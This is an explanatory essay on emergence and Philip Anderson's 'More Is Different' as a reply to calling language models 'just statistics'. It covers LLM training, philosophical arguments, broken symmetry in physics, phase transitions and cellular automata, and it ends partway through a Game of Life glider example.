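# Emergence and "More Is Different" as Replies to the Claim That AI Is "Just Statistics"

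## What the dismissal says and what the emergence reply answers

Emergence is the appearance of properties in a whole system that its parts do not have. Market prices come out of many separate trades, and an ant colony behaves in ways that would be hard to guess from watching one ant. The physicist Philip Anderson gave the idea its best-known slogan in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", and people now use it as a stock answer in arguments about artificial intelligence. Most of those arguments concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People often dismiss such a system as "just statistics" or "just autocomplete". This reductive dismissal offers the claim that an AI system is "just" its low-level mechanism as a reason not to take its abilities or risks seriously. The emergence reply is that a true description of the parts does not settle what the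 whole can do.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose the shape of the formula and the procedure for adjusting the numbers, but not the numbers themselves. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives unusually full figures for a current example because the team released its data and code along with the models. The largest model in the family has 61 layers and about 379 billion parameters.

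The network does not work on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's software cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", an example given by the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The large K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer transforms those lists, giving more weight to the earlier tokens that matter most for the one in hand. That is how a layer can connect "it" with the noun it stands for. At the end comes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

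$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text so far and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

Training starts from random parameters, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The network receives some real text, such as "The cat is on the", and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the right token. An untrained network that spreads probability evenly over K2-Horizon's vocabulary has a loss of $\ln 250{,}624$, or about 12.4, while one that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. An algorithm called backpropagation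 works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would have lowered the loss, and the program shifts each parameter slightly in that direction. It then repeats the process with more text. The largest K2-Horizon model trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully selected material.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces what developers call a base model, which continues text. Kelsey Piper demonstrates this in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), an article for the magazine The Argument. Piper asked GPT-2, a small and old base model, who was president in 1880. The model continued the question as if it were a fragment of a history book, adding an invented clause about a president who resigned under fire.

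Chatbots behave differently because developers train them further. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns from demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same request, and a second model learns to score answers as those people would. Those scores then guide further changes to the network's parameters. Where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, the check can supply the score. The K2-Horizon team trained five versions of its largest model this way, each in a different domain, such as search or scientific reasoning. Each version acted in an environment such as a search engine or a sandboxed computer, a verifier scored the outcome, and the updates made successful behavior more likely. The team then merged the five versions into one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,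 written by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from these later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone.

Piper concludes that today's chatbots are not simply next-token predictors. A reader objected beneath the article that they all are, at every stage, since further training only shifts the probabilities. They disagree partly over the word "predict". The reader is right that every model described above still takes in tokens and puts out probabilities for the next one. But in reinforcement learning, no existing document supplies the correct next token. The model is trained on a score for how things turned out, so the probabilities stop being estimates of how some text continues and become something more like a policy for choosing tokens. So although all these models produce one token at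 a time, the claim that they only predict text is strictly true only of the base model.

### The dismissal as an argument

The dismissal usually turns up as a remark. Stephen Turner (2026), in *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think*, collects several from social media, among them "fancy autocomplete" and "just a glorified search engine". Piper's target is a June 2025 article in The Atlantic by Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that language models produce text by informed guesses about the next word, without thinking, and do not understand anything at all. The newsletter Today in Tabs, in *A.I. Isn't People*, rejects the common statement that nobody really knows how these models work. It cites a complete language model that the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote in 200 lines of code, and adds that the big companies' models differ from it only in scale and efficiency. (For anyone who holds that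 more is different, "only in scale" is the very thing in dispute.)

What people infer from such descriptions varies. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), an exasperated blog post, lists three usual endings: that the models cannot do some task, that they are not really thinking, or that they are only guessing. The version that matters for warnings about AI goes further, and written out in full it looks like this:

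1. A language model is nothing but a mechanism that predicts tokens from the statistics of text.
2. No such mechanism can have real abilities, as opposed to the appearance of them.
3. So a language model has no real abilities.
4. The dangers that people warn about would require real abilities.
5. So those dangers are not real.

Defenders of language models have described the last two steps more openly than most people who rely on those steps. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, write that if everyone accepted the "just", it would be hard to see why such systems might pose an existential threat, or how anyone could blame them for biased outputs. Piper likewise says that the claim, if true, would be grounds to dismiss both Silicon Valley's hype and warnings that AIs might act against human interests.

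People usually leave premise 2 unstated. Someone who says "it's just autocomplete" states premise 1 and implies premise 2 with the word "just." Millière and Buckner call the resulting mistake the Redescription Fallacy, which is to conclude that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity because its workings can also be described in plainer, deflating terms. Their example is a piano, which consists of hammers that hit strings, yet nobody infers from this that it cannot produce harmony. They say an argument of this form is valid if it comes with evidence that a system of the kind described is inherently incapable of the capacity in question, which is the evidence that would support premise 2.

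Piper disputes premise 1, arguing that it describes only the first stage of training. Grzankowski and colleagues also dispute it, with an argument about what gives a thing its function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy when its makers redesigned it for children, adding colors and molds. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, yet its makers seem never to have reworked the basic product for that use, so on this view it remains a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers rework them to answer questions and give advice. The three philosophers also ask why the reduction should stop at tokens, since token prediction is itself only arithmetic and a determined reductionist would call the model a number cruncher. "Next-token predictor" is a better description than "number cruncher" because developers optimized the arithmetic for predicting tokens. By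 the same reasoning, later training for answering questions justifies an even higher-level description.

The emergence reply leaves premise 1 standing and rejects premise 2.

### Turner's essay, premise by premise

Turner, who works at the University of Virginia, published the essay on March 3, 2026. It is short and polemical, and its argument comes apart cleanly into steps:

1. Language models do predict the next token, and the chips they run on do come from sand.
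2. A human being is, in just the same sense, a collection of atoms obeying the laws of physics. Every memory and every decision consists of particles interacting.
3. Human beings nevertheless think, remember and decide.
4. So a correct low-level description of a system can leave out things that are true of the system at a higher level.
5. "Just next-token prediction" has the same form as "just a collection of atoms".
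6. So the remark about tokens, though correct, does not show that language models lack interesting abilities.

For step 4, Turner borrows a definition from the physicist Sean Carroll, who treats emergence as a relation between two theories of the same thing, one about its small parts and one about the whole. Each theory has its own vocabulary, and the rules for the whole are compatible with the rules for the parts and in principle derivable from them. For example, an astronomer can describe the Earth's orbit using the planet's center of mass, position and velocity, without specifying the position of any atom. Turner then cites Anderson for the idea that new concepts appear at each level of complexity.

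A reader can reject the argument at several points. Step 2 states materialism outright, and Turner adds that consciousness is nothing more than electrochemical signaling and that free will, as most people conceive it, does not exist. Anyone who thinks there is more to a person than atoms will not accept the comparison. Steps 3 and 5 also differ, because everybody already agrees that people think, while the abilities of language models are in dispute. The comparison can therefore show that the dismissal does not follow and still leave open what the models can do. Turner also gives the opinion that the patterns in these systems are interesting, useful or important enough to deserve their own vocabulary. In the essay, Turner acknowledges real limitations, failure modes and risks, and does not claim that models are conscious or that their abilities arrive suddenly.

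The comparison refutes premise 2 of the dismissal if the premise means that nothing made of simple, mindless parts can have real abilities, because a thinking person made of atoms is a counterexample. But a critic may mean only that fitting a network to the statistics of text cannot produce real abilities, even if evolution produced them with neurons. Facts about atoms don't refute that narrower claim, so an answer to it has to look at language models themselves.

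Scott Alexander had taken a step in that direction a week earlier in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander argues that the dismissers confuse what training rewards with what happens inside the trained network. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. His example for language models is a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic of how Claude places line breaks. A line break is a token, so placing one is literally next-token prediction. In Alexander's account, the network tracks the number of characters in a line as positions along coiled curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares two counts by rotating the curves. Training on next-token prediction produced this mechanism, but "predicts the next token" doesn't describe how it works.

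### Four meanings of "emergence"

Turner uses "emergence" to mean a relation between descriptions. Others in the debate use the word for quite different things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but is hard or impossible to work out except by running or observing the system. The physics blog Backreaction (2020) gives the example of electrical conductivity, which is a property of a material but makes no sense for a single electron, though physicists can in principle derive it from the constituents. David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, requires only that the phenomenon be unexpected given the low-level principles. Mark Bedau's account is stricter. As Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes summarize it in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*,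 a weakly emergent state can be predicted only by simulating every step that leads to it. Conductivity would probably not count as weakly emergent under that definition.

Strong emergence is a much bigger claim. Chalmers applies the term where truths about the whole could not be deduced from truths about the parts, even with complete knowledge of the parts and unlimited computing power. He regards consciousness as a clear case. Bedau finds the category mysterious and hard to describe scientifically. Turner's essay does not rely on strong emergence, because under Carroll's definition the higher-level rules can be derived in principle.

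The remaining two meanings belong to machine learning, and an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates them. One could call the first "unprogrammed." Programmers write the learning procedure, the parameters start as random numbers, and people find out after training what the network can do. Nobody types in the fact that apples grow on trees, or the rule that the verb "bring" takes an object. A car's designers, by contrast, can explain it part by part. In this sense every ability of a neural network is emergent, including the mundane ones and those its developers hoped for, so CSET calls emergence the rule in deep learning.

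The other machine-learning meaning of emergence is the sudden appearance of an ability with scale, which covers the size of a model, its training data and the computation used to train it. In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them then at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. CSET points out that they also meant abilities that appear abruptly and that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models' scores. This is what "emergent ability" normally means in writing about language models.

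An ability can be emergent in one of these senses but not another. Skill at predicting text is unprogrammed but not sudden, since it improves smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation. Turner's argument needs only weak emergence and would be unaffected if every ability of every model had grown gradually. A warning that a slightly larger model might abruptly learn to find and exploit critical software flaws, which is CSET's example, does depend on suddenness, or at least on a failure of prediction. Neither argument needs strong emergence, which CSET says does not apply to deep learning.

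### Ability, understanding and consciousness

People also disagree about what the whole is supposed to have that the parts lack. The least demanding answer is the ability to do a task under stated conditions, which anyone can check by setting the task. Piper reports that Claude, when asked, put GPT-2 on a laptop in less than five minutes and repaired a crashing video game after finding and reading a screenshot of the error message.

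Understanding is harder to define. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *AI Has Already Run Us Over the Cliff* observes that there is no wide agreement on what it means to understand something, whether language or a combustion engine. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 to describe a language model as stringing words together without knowing what they mean. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this is a separate claim from "just a next-token predictor". A mechanism that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to their meaning, and actual parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything.

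Whether a system is conscious, meaning whether it feels like anything to be that system, is a further question. The neuroscientist Seth treats consciousness and intelligence as distinct in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, which asks whether AI could be conscious as well as intelligent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, defends ascribing mental states to them in a metaphysically undemanding sense, without treating every such ascription as a claim about higher cognition or consciousness.

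Harper's article denies that language models understand, are smart, think or feel. Only ability matters for the step from "no real abilities" to "no real dangers". A program that can break into a computer network can do so whether or not it understands networks in some richer sense or feels anything. Warnings that an AI might act on its own against human interests involve more than skill at a task, but they too are about behavior. A critic could therefore be right that language models have no inner life without having refuted the warnings. The comparison with the brain can lead to the opposite mistake. Neurons give rise to consciousness as well as skill, so a reader can easily take the emergence reply as an argument for conscious machines, although Turner claims only "patterns and capabilities" for the models.

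## Anderson's argument from physics: broken symmetry

Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) is a four-page essay in *Science* about molecules, atomic nuclei and crystals. Its argument is about symmetry and is more specific than the line Turner takes from it. The word "emergence" does not appear in the essay.

Anderson, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was taking a side in a professional dispute. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which explains phenomena using known laws. Anderson had recently heard a leader in materials science repeat this distinction at a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, and urge the participants to accept that there were few or no such problems.

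### What Anderson accepts and what he denies

Anderson begins by fully accepting what he calls the reductionist hypothesis, as his opponents do. It holds that one set of fundamental laws controls everything we know in detail, including the workings of our minds. He also denies that large things obey different fundamental laws from small ones, since all the matter in his examples obeys ordinary electrodynamics and quantum theory.

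Anderson denies the constructionist hypothesis, the belief that whoever knows the fundamental laws can start from them and rebuild the rest of science. This doesn't follow from the reductionist hypothesis, though it is easy to assume it does, because the laws can control how things behave without anyone being able to work out that behavior from them.

Anderson then orders the sciences so that the things each one studies obey the laws of the one below it. Many-body physics rests on particle physics, chemistry on many-body physics, molecular biology on chemistry, and so on up to the social sciences. Yet he denies that any of them is "just applied" physics, chemistry or biology, where "just" has the same meaning as in "just autocomplete".

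### From ammonia to crystals

To support the denial, Anderson goes through a series of systems and asks whether the state of each has the same symmetry as the laws that govern it. He starts with ammonia, NH₃, which chemists draw as a pyramid with three positively charged hydrogen atoms at the base and a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the top. With its negative charge at one end, this pyramid has an electric dipole moment. As a graduate student Anderson found this strange, because a professor was teaching that nothing in a stationary state, one that does not change with time, can have a dipole moment. The relevant laws are the same for left and right, so a state that favors one direction cannot be stationary.

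Both the chemists and the professor were right, because the pyramid does not last. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen tunnel, which means passing through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. It comes out on the other side of the hydrogens and the molecule has turned inside out. If $L$ and $R$ are the two pyramids, the stationary states are equal mixtures of them:

$$|\pm\rangle = \frac{|L\rangle \pm |R\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}$$

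These two mixtures differ slightly in energy, by an amount $\Delta$. A molecule that starts out as $L$ with dipole moment $d_0$ has, after a time $t$, an average dipole moment of

$$d(t) = d_0 \cos\left(\frac{2\pi \Delta t}{h}\right)$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant. The dipole swings back and forth and averages out to zero. Anderson puts the frequency at about $3 \times 10^{10}$ per second. *Perspective* (2013), an article on using molecular spectra to look for changes in the constants of nature, has an energy difference of 0.8 cm⁻¹ in the units of spectroscopy. Multiplying by the speed of light turns that into $2.4 \times 10^{10}$ per second, so Anderson's round number was close.

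Anderson also writes that phosphine, PH₃, which has a phosphorus atom in place of ammonia's nitrogen, inverts at one-tenth of the ammonia frequency. That figure is far too high. In *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule* (2016), Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko report that nobody had observed phosphine's inversion in more than 80 years of attempts. They calculated an energy difference of $10^{-10}$ cm⁻¹ or less for the molecule in its lowest state, which corresponds to about three inversions a second at most, a billionth of Anderson's rate. The barrier in phosphine is wider than in ammonia and more than five times as high, and tunneling rates fall exponentially as barriers grow.

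The mistake doesn't weaken the argument. It means only that phosphine belongs with the next molecule in the series, phosphorus trifluoride (PF₃), which contains much heavier fluorine atoms. Nobody had seen PF₃ invert at a measurable rate either, although Anderson says that in theory it would do so in a reasonable time.

These three molecules are awkward examples of "more is different" because they all have four atoms. They differ in the mass of their atoms and the size of the barrier. The number of parts only becomes relevant with sugar, which has about 40 atoms. Every sugar molecule that a living organism makes twists in the same direction, and it never flips into its mirror image, either by tunneling or by heat at normal temperatures. Anyone who studies sugar therefore has to ignore inversion and treat the handedness as fixed. The laws of physics still permit the mirror image. A chemist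 who synthesizes sugar close to thermal equilibrium gets equal numbers of both forms, and it took living things to produce a surplus of one.

Crystals can break symmetry without such help. In some of them, every repeating cell has a dipole moment and all the moments point the same way, because that arrangement has the lowest energy. The opposite arrangement has exactly the same energy, and in certain crystals an electric field can switch one into the other. On its own, though, such a crystal would take longer than the age of the universe to switch, because a huge number of atoms would have to change over. The professor's theorem about stationary states still holds for the crystal, but it is useless for predicting what the crystal will do.

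By broken symmetry, Anderson means that a large system settles into a state less symmetrical than the laws that govern it, and gains new properties as a result. The atoms of a crystal, for example, keep fixed positions relative to one another, so a push on one end moves the whole crystal. This makes the crystal rigid, which no single atom can be. Anderson's most spectacular example is superconductors, metals that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Their electrons form pairs, and the pairs behave like one wave with the same phase (the point a wave has reached in its cycle) everywhere. The superconductor has a particular phase even though the laws don't favor any phase over another.

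### Why sharp transitions need infinitely many particles

Anderson says that matter undergoes mathematically sharp phase transitions in the "$N \to \infty$ limit", where $N$ is the number of particles, although any real piece of matter has finitely many.

Take a magnet. In the standard simplified model, the Ising model, each site of a lattice holds a "spin" that points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighboring spins have less energy when they agree. An arrangement $s$ with energy $H(s)$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-H(s)/kT}$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant. The magnet's overall properties all follow from the sum of these terms:

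$$Z = \sum_s e^{-H(s)/kT}$$

One of those properties is the magnetization $m$, the average spin. It is the magnet's order parameter, a quantity that is zero while the symmetry between up and down is intact and nonzero once the magnet has broken it. At a sharp transition, the order parameter or its rate of change would jump. But each term in $Z$ varies smoothly with the temperature and any outside magnetic field, and a sum of finitely many smooth terms is smooth. An infinite sum can have a jump or a kink, which is why Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, concludes that phase transitions occur only in infinite systems.

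A toy case makes this easier to see. A single spin in an outside field has a magnetization of $m = \tanh h$, where $h$ is the strength of the field relative to the temperature. Now suppose that $N$ spins grip one another so tightly that they can only flip together. Only two arrangements remain, and the formula becomes

$$m = \tanh(Nh)$$

For one spin, $m$ rises from −0.76 to 0.76 as $h$ rises from −1 to 1. For $10^{23}$ spins, about the number of atoms in nine grams of iron, the same change happens over a range $10^{23}$ times narrower. The curve is still smooth, but no instrument could distinguish it from a jump. Real spins are not coupled this rigidly, but *Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) describes the same steepening in the full Ising model below its critical temperature.

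The toy formula also shows how a system can break a symmetry even though its laws remain symmetric. With no outside field, $m$ is zero for every finite $N$, because the magnet is as likely to be up as down. If $N$ goes to infinity first and the field then shrinks to zero, $m$ stays at 1, because even the smallest field fixes the direction of an infinite magnet permanently.

The need for infinity was not obvious to physicists. Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote at a 1937 meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals. Taken literally, Kadanoff's conclusion is absurd. Norton points out in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions* that it would mean anyone who watches ice melt has refuted the atomic theory of matter. Butterfield endorses Paul Mainwood's solution, in which a finite system undergoes a phase transition if its infinite counterpart has a true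 singularity and the finite system is large enough, or its change steep enough. "Large enough" is vague, but so is "boil", and the proposal allows the finite amount of water in a kettle to boil.

This matters for AI because every neural network is finite. An abrupt change in a network that looks smooth up close may still be like a phase transition, since boiling would also look smooth at sufficient magnification. But a steep curve from a network of one size is weak evidence for a transition. Physicists look for a change that gets steeper as the system gets larger, and even then, McKenzie (2025) notes in the review *Emergence*, there are many subtleties in how to plot data from finite simulations.

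### The thirty years of superconductivity

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, when the resistance of a sample of mercury vanished at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the explanation in 1957. The biographical memoir *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025) gives both dates. By Anderson's count, physicists had every fundamental law they needed 30 years before anyone used those laws to explain superconductivity.

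Anderson offers this delay as evidence against the constructionist hypothesis, and it is quite good evidence. The physicists of the 1930s already knew how superconductors behave, so they only had to derive that behavior, not predict it, and this still took a generation.

Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer's theory eventually derived the superconducting state from the behavior of electrons and the vibrations of a metal's atoms. The delay in finding it therefore cannot show that superconductivity is underivable from the laws, and it doesn't support strong emergence. Physicists had lacked the idea that electrons pair up. Anderson tells a similar story about the atomic nucleus. Physicists pictured it as a featureless ball until the 1950s, when they realized, without any new law, that it can be shaped like a football or a plate. He adds that three or ten particles whirling about each other have no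 definite shape, and that "shape" has a rigorous meaning only for infinitely many. Someone who started with the laws and a computer would therefore have to solve a problem about infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite nucleus.

The difficulty of such derivations changes over time, however. Anderson challenged his readers to start from quantum mechanics and predict the inversion of ammonia without using the molecule's pyramidal shape as an intermediate step. The 2016 phosphine calculation partly meets this challenge. Sousa-Silva and colleagues solved the quantum mechanical equations for the motion of the atoms, using one energy surface computed from theory and a second version adjusted to fit measured spectra. The two versions gave the same results to four significant figures. The calculation thus predicted in detail an inversion that no one had ever observed. But its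 coordinates already described a molecule that turns inside out, so it assumed the pyramidal shape from the start.

### Emergence and deduction together

Butterfield, a philosopher of physics, holds that behavior can be emergent even if people can deduce it from the parts, and phase transitions are one of his main examples. Someone who calls a language model "just matrix multiplication" may be arguing that its outputs cannot contain anything new because they all follow by arithmetic from the parameters and the input. That argument assumes, contrary to Butterfield, that what people can deduce from the parts cannot be emergent.

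By emergence Butterfield means behavior that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class, usually the behavior of the system's parts. Novel behavior has features that the comparison class lacks. Robust behavior stays the same under various assumptions about that class or, in the gloss of Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, is reproducible enough for systematic study. Reduction means deduction. A theory of the whole, $T_t$, reduces to a theory of the parts, $T_b$, if it follows from $T_b$ together with definitions $D$ that connect the two vocabularies:

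$$T_b \;\&\; D \;\Rightarrow\; T_t$$

These definitions seem to conflict, because a valid deduction adds no content to its premises and so should not produce anything novel. Butterfield's answer is to take a limit. In the toy magnet, $\tanh(Nh)$ is smooth for every finite $N$, but as $N$ grows the curves approach a function with a jump at $h = 0$. The jump is novel because no finite magnet has it, yet it can be deduced from the finite formulas by ordinary mathematics. For physical systems, which are always finite, Butterfield claims only a weaker novelty, such as a change steep enough to look like a jump. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), Butterfield concludes that emergence and reduction are logically independent, so either can occur without the other.

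McKenzie's impression is that most physicists think physics contains only this mild kind of emergence, but he reports that Ellis and Drossel see strong emergence in condensed matter. They argue that "microscopic" explanations often depend on macroscopic concepts foreign to the microscopic theory. In Butterfield's scheme those concepts enter through $D$, so the dispute is over whether $D$ contains only definitions or also assumptions about the world.

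Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, go further than Anderson. They prove that many large-scale properties of infinite, repeating Ising lattices cannot in general be derived from a description of the spins, although some particular lattices have known solutions. The proof depends on the lattice being infinite. A lattice of $N$ spins has only $2^N$ arrangements, and a computer could in principle go through them all. A language model is also finite, and anyone who has its parameters can calculate what it will do with a given text by running it.

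So a defender of language models can accept the critic's full account of the arithmetic and still ask whether the models have abilities that their parts lack. Norton's note helps explain why the two sides so often argue about different things. It separates three levels of description for something like a magnet: a few molecules, all of the molecules together, and the thermodynamic level of temperature and pressure. Philosophers who say that physicists have reduced phase transitions usually mean the step from all of the molecules to thermodynamics, where the deduction works. Physicists who call phase transitions emergent mean the step from a few molecules to all of them, because nobody can properly explain boiling by studying a few molecules and scaling up. Both claims are true, and Norton reads Anderson as making the physicists' claim.

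In a language model, Norton's three levels correspond roughly to the operations of one artificial neuron, all the operations of the trained network, and a description such as "it translates French." "It is all arithmetic" reduces the ability to the operations of the whole network. "No single neuron can translate French" compares one neuron with the whole network. These statements don't contradict each other. Researchers who study scale usually make a third comparison, between a small model and a large one trained separately. This is less like adding atoms to a crystal than it sounds, because the small model is not part of the large one.

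Norton also gives cases that Anderson's title leaves out, in which a larger system differs from a smaller one only in quantity. One molecule in a box of volume $V$ exerts an average pressure of $kT/V$, and $N$ molecules of an ideal gas exert $N$ times that pressure, $NkT/V$. A good deal of chemistry works this way too. For example, two molecules of hydrogen react with one of oxygen, so two moles react with one mole. Anderson ends the essay with a story in which Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies that they have more money. The pressure of an ideal gas fits Hemingway's view that the difference is only one of quantity.

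A critic of language models can accept everything in Anderson's essay and still maintain that they differ from simpler word statistics only as Hemingway said the rich differ from others, by having more. On this view, a language model is a bigger table of word statistics, with better scores and nothing new. The essay contains no argument against this. It shows that knowing the parts does not settle what the whole can do, and that some large systems have properties their parts lack, but finding out whether a given system is one of them takes observation. Gases also show that the answer can differ from one property to another. A real gas condenses into a liquid when cooled far enough, a change that nobody could find by multiplying the behavior of one molecule. It is therefore more useful to ask about one ability at a time than to ask whether language models as such are "different."

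### What would be the broken symmetry in a neural network?

Anderson was cautious about extending the argument beyond physics. After some admitted speculation about DNA and the timing of life processes, he writes that there "may well be no useful parallel" between the way complexity appears in simple physical systems and the way it appears in "truly complex cultural and biological ones". The one parallel he allows is that predicting a whole from its parts should be almost impossible everywhere, while taking a whole apart to study it can be fruitful.

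Anderson did take an interest in neural networks. According to the memoir, he encouraged John Hopfield, who was developing a model of them, to look at spin glasses, magnets in which the forces between spins are random and the spins can stand for neurons. By the time of his Physics Today column *Is Complexity Physics?* (Anderson, 1991), he was using the phrase "emergent property" for the new symmetry of a large system. In the column he listed neural networks and artificial intelligence among the fields that physicists were moving into, but he also warned against forcing such fields together. He wanted specific mechanisms that people could test.

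Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, tie "more is different" to a control variable whose change drives an order parameter. In the magnet, the control variable is the outside field or the temperature, and the order parameter is the magnetization. Networks like Hopfield's, which store memories as stable patterns of activity, also have both. The control variable is the number of stored memories per neuron, and a natural order parameter is the overlap between the network's state and the memory it should recall. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that recall collapses abruptly when the number of memories per neuron passes a certain threshold.

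In networks that learn by gradual adjustment, as language models do, the obvious symmetry is that the units in a layer are interchangeable. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer with $n$ units has $n!$ equivalent arrangements. Networks with the common "ReLU" unit, which passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, have a second symmetry, since doubling everything coming into a unit and halving everything going out also leaves the function unchanged. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe how units that are statistically alike at the start of training can come to specialize. They say only that this is reminiscent of symmetry breaking, because the exact interchangeability survives training. The order parameter depends on the model, as does whether there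 is any sharp transition.

*Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (2026) makes the bolder claim that spontaneous symmetry breaking itself occurs in language models. It reports this among attention heads (the components that connect each token with earlier ones) and even among single nodes within a head, which come to specialize in a few tokens. It also identifies random starting values as a necessary condition. If all the heads in a layer began with identical parameters, training would change them in the same way and they would never differ.

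Hidden units in a neural network specialize for a different reason than the one in Anderson's argument. In physics, small systems keep their symmetry because they tunnel back and forth between states, while large ones get stuck in one state. A network has no tunneling. Its developers give the units random initial differences, which training then enlarges. The resulting specialization is probably essential to learning, but it does not depend on size, since the same method would work with two hidden units as well as with two million.

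Researchers can build a closer analogy on purpose. Iqbal, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation*, designed networks whose units hold complex numbers, each with a magnitude and an angle. If every number entering the inner layers turns through the same angle, every number leaving them turns by that angle too. Their order parameter $c$ is the average squared size of the signals that the units pass on. While $c$ is small, it changes from layer $l$ to the next according to

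$$c^{\,l+1} \approx \sigma_W^2\, c^{\,l}$$

where $\sigma_W$ measures the spread of the random starting weights. If $\sigma_W$ is below 1, the signal shrinks at every layer until it is zero, and zero looks the same from every angle, so the symmetry is intact. Above 1 the signal settles at some nonzero size and has to have an angle, which the input determines. When Iqbal and colleagues trained networks 100 layers deep to classify pictures of clothing, learning appeared to begin just where $c$ became nonzero.

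This example has a symmetry, an order parameter and a transition at a point that theory predicts. But the researchers built in the symmetry themselves, and it is unrelated to the task. They also say that their order parameter differs from the kind in statistical mechanics, which usually measures how well the parts line up with one another. The control variable is the spread of the weights, not the size of the network. Much the same is true of *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025), which maps the behavior of a network with two hidden layers. In one region the network learns well, in another it does not learn, and in a third random fluctuations prevent learning. The boundaries come partly from a symmetry-breaking argument, but the choice of training settings determines which region the network is in.

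None of this work identifies a symmetry that a language model breaks when, with more parameters and data, it becomes able to add numbers or write working code. McKenzie regards finding the right symmetry and order parameter as the hard part even in physics, where it often took brilliant insight and sometimes led to a Nobel Prize. For now, "phase transition" is a metaphor when applied to language models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also relays this caution, on the grounds that deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium. Physicists studying superconductivity could measure resistance and agree on when it had vanished, even before they had a theory. McKenzie writes that language-model researchers are still struggling to agree on a metric that would show a clear discontinuity.

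## Cellular automata: what simple rules can produce

Few readers can check Anderson's physics, but cellular automata illustrate the same kind of point with much simpler systems. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, with a rule that determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbors. Every cell follows the same rule, and all cells update at once. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced these systems in the 1940s to simulate self-reproduction. Whoever writes the rule knows the entire "physics" of the grid, so surprising behavior can't be the result of an undiscovered law.

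### A glider in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised the best-known automaton, the Game of Life, which Gardner (1970) introduced to the public in *The Game of Life, Part I*. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbors, counting diagonals. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbors are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbors are on.

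Many small patterns come to nothing. A single cell or a pair vanishes at the first step, as Gardner notes, and so do three cells unless at least one of them has two neighbors. The five cells below, marked #, last longer:

```
Time 0     Time 1     Time 2     Time 3     Time 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
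. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At time 0, the top cell and the bottom-left cell each have only one neighbor that is on, so they turn off. The cell at the left end of the second row and the cell below the middle of the third row each have exactly three, so they turn on. Two cells turn off and two turn on in each later step as well. By time 4 the pattern, called a glider, has its original shape again, one cell lower and one cell to the right, and the cycle repeats.

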